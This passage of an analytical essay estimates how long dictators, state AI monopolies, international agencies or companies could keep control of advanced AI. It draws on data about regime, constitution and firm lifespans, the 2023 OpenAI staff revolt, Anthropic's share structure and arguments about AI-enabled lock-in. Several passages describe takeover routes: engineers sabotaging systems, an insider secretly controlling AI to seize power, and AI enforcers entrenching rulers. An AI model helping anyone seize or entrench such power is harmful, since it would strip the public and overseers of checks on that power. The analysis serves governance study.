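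Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think the more immediate danger comes from the people who build and maintain the systems, whom they call digital praetorians. AI systems still need these people, although one prominent researcher told Gunitsky in summer 2026 that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. The ruler cannot check the engineers' work. They could delay an alert by a few hours, alter what appears on his screen or make a recognition system fail on the day a rival marches on the capital. Russia's government already treats such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving the country after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it exempted them from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and cut their employers' taxes.

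A few hundred engineers are easier to watch and to pay than an army. A ruler could pay 500 engineers two million dollars a year each with the wages of 100,000 soldiers who earn 10,000 dollars a year. But each engineer could do far more damage than a soldier. Suppose 20 of them can each disable the system alone, and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning against the ruler in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent. If any change to the system required three engineers to act together, the chance that at least three of the 20 turn in the same year would be only about 0.1 per cent. This rule works like the divided commands that rulers already use against coups, and has similar weaknesses. It slows repairs, and it fails if the engineers talk to each other and agree on a price.

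Engineers might also become the ruler's allies against everyone else. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, notes that Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees AI, and that the government promotes firms that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these firms owe their success to Xi, they could give him a new base of support and more freedom from the party's established elites. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this has gone.

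Most dictators cannot build advanced AI at home and have to rent it from abroad. American companies, for instance, will run a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi central to the Emirates' plans for automation. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police depended on such a model would have lost it for weeks because of a decision in Washington. Rulers have used foreign guards since Byzantine times because such guards have few ties to local rivals, but the guards' home governments usually cannot disarm them overnight.

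AI suppliers can also refuse. Gregory's *From oversight to coercion* describes how Anthropic declined to remove safeguards that prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. The company could refuse, as Xu Qinxian did in 1989, but the government could punish it and look for another supplier. Such a refusal protects the public only if the other capable suppliers refuse too, and there may be very few such suppliers.

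Davidson and colleagues expect AI to eventually take over AI development, which would remove most of the engineers. The ruler would then have even fewer people to bargain with, but also fewer who could tell him whether the machines still worked as he intended. Niu (2026) compares this to imperial China, where emperors kept formal authority while the real capacity to govern passed to the ministers who handled the paperwork. An emperor who suspected a minister could ask a rival minister to investigate. A ruler who relied on AI for both the work and the inspection would need an independent way to check it. The most obvious way is to use people, but then he would depend on them again.

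## What the evidence predicts for a lasting body that controls AI

A dictator with an automated army could control advanced AI, but so could a government that owned all the most capable systems, an international agency that held them under a treaty, or a company so far ahead that its rivals could not compete. Of the last three, only the government monopoly closely resembles the regimes in the post-war data, and that government could be democratic. The records of constitutions, international organisations and companies may be better guides to how long the agency or the company would keep control.

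### How long other institutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 they found, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82. Half of all constitutions end within 18 years, and only 19 per cent last 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

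A constitution and a regime can end at different times. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, mostly under authoritarian governments, while Chile kept the constitution of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship after becoming a democracy. Data on constitutions therefore measure how long formal rules last, and data on dictatorships measure how long a group keeps power, both of which matter for a body that controls AI.

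Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main threat to a constitution. A leader who finds a limit inconvenient can respect it, amend it or throw out the whole constitution, depending on how much resistance he expects and how hard the constitution is to amend. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s Brazil's president faced a similar limit under a constitution that was easier to amend. He had the limit changed, and the constitution survived.

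A constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. If the risk stayed constant, the annual failure rates would be about 0.7 and 4 per cent. At the lower rate, a regime would have an even chance of lasting a century. But an easily amended constitution lasts partly because its contents change. Founders who want their organisation to survive may therefore need different rules from founders who want to preserve its original goals.

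International organisations last longer than constitutions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, studied 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39 per cent) had ended by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, but this figure excludes the survivors, so it greatly understates how long such organisations last. The share that ended in each decade is more informative. It implies that roughly 1 per cent of organisations ended each year between 1980 and 2009, and roughly 3 per cent each year in the 1930s and 1940s.

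In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and three co-authors examined more than 25,000 firms listed on North American stock markets. About half disappeared from the listings within a decade, and old firms were as likely to disappear as young ones.

| Institution | What counts as its end | Approximate annual rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships, 1946–2010 | A new ruling group or new basic rules | 4.9% | 14 years |
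| Constitutions, 1789–2006 | Replacement or suspension | 3.8% | 18 years |
| International organisations, 1980–2009 | Dissolution, replacement, merger or ten years of inactivity | 1.1% | 63 years |
| Listed companies, 1950–2009 | Leaving the stock market, often through a merger | 6.7% | 10 years |

Some of these differences come from the definitions. A company that merges with another may keep its managers and products, and when an international organisation ended, another absorbed it or took over its work in nearly half of cases. The ten-year rule for inactivity is also imperfect. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 but resumed in 2012, while an AI agency that had done nothing for nine years would still count as a survivor.

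### Territory, exit and purpose

A state controls a territory and the people in it, whereas an agency or company keeps its computers on land that some government controls. That government can cut off the electricity, seize the building or forbid the company to serve its customers, as the American government did to Anthropic for part of June 2026. A company could escape this dependence only by becoming too powerful for any government to coerce. It would then effectively be a state, and the evidence on dictatorships would apply to it more directly.

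Leaving is also easier. East Germans risked being shot if they tried to cross the border, but employees can resign, investors can sell their shares and governments can withdraw from a treaty. An unpopular company is therefore more likely to lose staff than to face mass protests. Departures make control less secure if the people who leave take something essential with them, but they can also make it more secure, because the most discontented people are no longer there to cause trouble.

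States serve many purposes and can drop one without dissolving. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that general-purpose organisations tend to outlast specialised economic ones, probably because they can move into new work. Technical organisations also last well. The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and the Universal Postal Union from 1874. The First World War ended only two of the 19 technical organisations that existed in 1914, but it ended both security organisations.

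An agency that controlled AI would do technical work, but its decisions would affect which countries were militarily strongest. Governments fight over such decisions more than they fight over postal rates, so the long lives of technical organisations are probably a poor guide to how long the agency would last. The European commission that ran the lower Danube is a better one. Founded in 1856, it had its own ships, police and courts, and paid for them with dues from passing vessels. It survived the First World War, but only after the victors had changed its membership. It lasted 83 years, far longer than most dictatorships, but its authority did not protect it when the balance of power in Eastern Europe shifted, and it was dissolved in 1939. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, similarly finds that outside shocks are a leading reason such organisations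 end.

### Who could bring each body down

The earlier evidence on elites and enforcers suggests looking at whose cooperation each body needs and who could most usefully withdraw it.

| | State monopoly | International agency | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Head of government, security chiefs, heads of the AI programme | Governments of the leading members, senior officials | Founders, directors, large investors |
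| Enforcers | Soldiers, police and engineers, or machines | Inspectors, backed by members' armed forces | Engineers and security staff, backed by the host country's courts |
| Succession | Election, a party's decision or an heir | Members appoint a head for a fixed term | The board appoints a chief executive |
| Likeliest defectors | Officers and engineers | A powerful member state | Senior researchers, or founders who join a rival |

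In a state monopoly, engineers as well as officers could bring the ruler down. In a democracy, the greater danger may be that an elected leader who controls the only advanced AI refuses to hand it over after losing an election. Leaders with this kind of ambition have ended many constitutions.

An agency's head matters less to its survival than its members do. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave. But the departure of a leading regional power is associated with survival, and many of these powers come back, often after the organisation has reformed. This pattern may not hold for AI. A country that leaves a fisheries organisation has reasons to return because it still shares the sea with the other members. A country with its own chips and researchers could leave an AI agency and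 build a rival system, and if it succeeded, it would have less reason to return.

A company depends most on a small number of people with rare skills, as the directors of OpenAI discovered in 2023.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

In November 2023, a non-profit board had legal control of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. No one disputed the board's legal right to do this, but it gave the staff little further explanation.

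Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and all but one of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

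The revolt fits Przeworski's argument that discontent matters once people have an organised alternative. Microsoft's offer allowed the employees to threaten to rebuild the company elsewhere within weeks, when otherwise they could have resigned only as individuals looking for work. As the list of signatures grew, employees could also see how many colleagues had already joined, which made signing less risky for the next person.

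It is harder to say whether legitimacy decided the outcome. Many employees may have thought the board had no right to act as it did without giving reasons. But they also owned shares, and Altman's dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about 86 billion dollars. Loyalty to Altman, money and a belief that the board had behaved unfairly all gave them reason to oppose the board. The case shows that a legal right to command was not enough when nearly all the staff refused to accept the decision.

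The threat worked because OpenAI could not replace its researchers. A company whose AI systems did most of the research could let 700 people leave and carry on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the share-offering filing of OpenAI's rival Anthropic as describing a business plan centered on self-improving AI. If such plans succeed, employees will lose much of the bargaining power they had in 2023.

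### Founders and trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October, describes a more elaborate system of control. Anthropic proposes to give one special share to a company that its seven founders own. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder questions but no right to profits. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Members of the public can buy ordinary shares, but according to the filing they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

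The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they can do so without losing control. Issuing new shares cannot dilute their majority either. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A quarrel would therefore let outsiders decide, so the founders have a reason to settle their differences, much as factions of a ruling party have a reason to stay together in Geddes's model.

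The founders' special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. If, for illustration, each founder had a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, there would be about an even chance that fewer than three remained after 20 years. The trust has no end date. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Control would thus pass gradually from the founders to the trustees, without anyone having to name a single heir.

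Neither group has complete control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors, and do not manage it or set its strategy. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. The trust agreement was not public when loops described the company's structure three weeks before the filing.

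This resembles the power-sharing that Boix and Svolik studied, in which a council restrains a leader only while its members can still remove him. Directors the trust has chosen could formally dismiss a founder who runs the company, but OpenAI's directors had the same power and lost their jobs when they used it. The trust's strength therefore depends on whether the staff would accept such a decision, and the founders start with an advantage because they hired many of them. Trustees who had earned the employees' confidence before a crisis would be better placed than OpenAI's directors were.

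Both companies also operate under American law. A court would normally enforce Anthropic's voting rules if a founder ignored them, whereas no court could make Stalin respect the Politburo. This is a good reason to expect less violence and fewer broken agreements in a company than in a dictatorship, but only while the company is weaker than the state whose courts enforce its rules.

### Which dangers matter most

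Some ways of losing control threaten survival more than others. In an invented example, a body has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year: 3 percentage points from its own insiders, 1 from popular revolt and 1 from outside attack. The table shows what happens if it removes some of these dangers and the others stay the same.

| Remaining dangers | Annual failure rate | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century |
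|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, revolt and outside attack | 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% |
| Insiders and outside attack | 4% | 17 years | 2% |
| Revolt and outside attack | 2% | 34 years | 13% |
| Outside attack | 1% | 69 years | 37% |

Ending the danger of revolt adds only 3.5 years to a regime's half-life while insiders remain a threat, but 35 years once they are under control. A ruler who has to choose would therefore do better to deal with insiders first, and would then have more reason to suppress the public. In this example, replacing disloyal officers with machines would prolong a regime's life much more than surveillance of ordinary citizens, the most visible use of AI in dictatorships today.

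In practice the dangers affect each other. Saddam Hussein protected himself from his officers in ways that weakened his army. If removing the danger from insiders tripled the danger from outside, the total annual risk would fall only from 5 to 4 per cent, and the half-life would be 17 years, instead of the 34 if the outside danger stayed the same. But a ruler whose guards were certain to obey would have less to fear from a crowd.

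The proportions would also differ between the three candidates. A state monopoly might come closest to the example, since insiders remove most of the dictators who lose power by force. An international agency would probably face most of its risk from member states, and a company would face it from competitors, departing staff and the host government. A company that perfectly controlled its employees might still last only a few years if a rival built a better system.

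### Whether AI could end the historical pattern

Every institution in these records depended on people who grew old, changed their minds and eventually died. Some scholars think AI could end this dependence. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make it technically possible to keep a set of values fixed and have institutions pursue them for millions of years or more. They call this lock-in, but do not claim that it would be good.

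The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before anyone had built such systems. He noted that soon after Stalin and Mao died, their successors abandoned much of their policy, and that totalitarian states always had to compete with freer countries that set a tempting example. A totalitarian world government would have no such competitors, and technology might prevent reformers from rising to the top. Caplan guessed about a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

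The case for lock-in begins with how institutions preserve their founders' aims. They have always had to rely on teaching or writing, which later generations interpret in their own way. A summary of *AGI and Lock-in* points out that writing preserves only a small part of what a person thinks, whereas AGI could preserve entire minds. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means and treating their answers as final.

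Digital storage could keep a file unchanged for a very long time, because errors can be corrected by comparing many copies. Applying its contents to new situations is harder. A copy of Madison's mind as it was in 1787 would know nothing about aircraft or the internet, so someone would have to teach it before it could rule on them. What it learned might change its views, as experience changed Madison's own. An AI system might avoid this problem by keeping its goals separate from its knowledge, but nobody has shown that they would stay separate in a system that keeps learning for centuries.

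Constitutions that are hard to amend tend not to last as long, because leaders who cannot amend them discard them. But a leader can do this only with other people's help. Elkins and colleagues describe a constitution as a way for citizens and officials to coordinate against a leader who oversteps his limits, which they rarely do because each is afraid to act alone. AI enforcers with identical instructions would not have this problem, so they could make a rigid constitution last, however badly it suited a later generation, provided that nobody could reprogram them.

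Lock-in also requires an end to succession. The forum post describes death as a natural limit on entrenched power, because new generations replace even the most secure rulers. An AI system has no natural lifespan, and medicine or digital copying might remove that limit for a human ruler.

Past successions suggest that an immortal ruler would help a regime survive less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a highly personalised regime that loses five leaders in a century has a 29 per cent chance of surviving all five deaths. If it also faces other dangers of 2 per cent a year, its chance of lasting the century is about 4 per cent. Removing the five deaths raises this to 13 per cent, so it would still probably fall. An immortal ruler would do more to preserve the regime's goals, because a leader's death affects policy more than survival. The Communist parties of China and the Soviet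 Union both outlived their most powerful leaders but soon changed direction.

Removing succession could even create new enemies. Eldest sons and Mexico's politicians were willing to wait because they expected the top post to become vacant. If it never did, ambitious subordinates could reach it only by force. This danger is much smaller if the ruler's subordinates are loyal machines, but it applies fully until they are.

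Finally, the institution has to defend itself against rebellion, invasion and unwelcome social change. For their strongest claims, Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and given it the means to defend itself. An institution with serious rivals would not meet this very demanding condition.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Whoever controlled that AI might gain a decisive lead before courts, parliaments or foreign governments could respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want democratic countries to share out data centres and chip production in advance, so that no single group can exclude the others.

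Rapid progress could equally make control less stable. If a century of change happens in ten years, the controller also has only ten years to cope with a century's worth of new weapons and rivals. Wars and political crises have ended many constitutions, and there is no obvious reason why faster shocks would be easier to survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is therefore more convincing about how someone could seize a dominant position than about how long they would keep it.

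The claim about millions of years also holds only if the risk of failure keeps falling. If the risk starts at 2 per cent a year but halves every 20 years, a body has about a 56 per cent chance of never failing. Some evidence points in this direction, since the failure rates of both constitutions and international organisations seem to level off at around fifty years. But a rate that levels off can stay above zero, and Sweden replaced a constitution in 1974 after 165 years. The decline may also have occurred because the weakest institutions failed early, not because the survivors grew stronger. No historical record is long enough to show whether the risk could keep falling for a thousand years, so the case for lock-in rests on reasoning about technology.

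### Personal, collegial and broadly accepted control

If one person controls advanced AI but still needs engineers, guards and officials, the best comparison is with personalist dictatorships. These failed at about 7 per cent a year in Geddes's earlier data, which gives them about an even chance of lasting ten years. The exact rate is uncertain, but dozens of cases and a clear explanation support the prediction that the main threat to the ruler will come from people close to him. That prediction becomes much less certain if machines that obey him replace those people. The regime could then last until he died or beyond, or end suddenly if the machines failed.

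Collegial control means that several people share decisions and can remove one another, as in a party's leadership or a group like Anthropic's founders and trustees. Party regimes failed at about 2 per cent a year, so a half-life of around 34 years is a reasonable starting estimate for a state, but too optimistic for a company with strong competitors. There is fairly good evidence that collegial control outlasts personal control, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from sharing power and how much from the circumstances in which strong parties arise.

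The greatest threat to shared control is that one member will take over. AI could make this easier, because a member who secretly controlled the systems would no longer need the others' votes. Requiring several people to approve any change to the systems would make a takeover harder, but the rule has to be in place before anyone has gained the advantage. It is much less certain that such rules would stop a determined insider, since nobody has tested them where the stakes were this high.

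Under broadly accepted control, most of the public and the staff would regard the rules as fair and could change them peacefully. Such control is moderately likely to last longest, given the durability of rich democracies and the 70 per cent survival rate of easily amended constitutions. Constitutions ratified by the public also last longer than others in democracies, though not in dictatorships, where a referendum confers little legitimacy. Broadly accepted control is also the kind least likely to keep its founders' goals, because later generations would use their power to change those goals.

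It is less clear that acceptance itself would make such a body last longer. Countries whose people accept their government also tend to be rich and peaceful, and no study has separated these causes well. The evidence that acceptance by staff matters is more direct, since OpenAI's employees overturned a lawful decision in five days. But staff and the public have influence only while the controllers need their work or obedience. If AI supplied both, a body that began with broad consent could lose it and stay in power.
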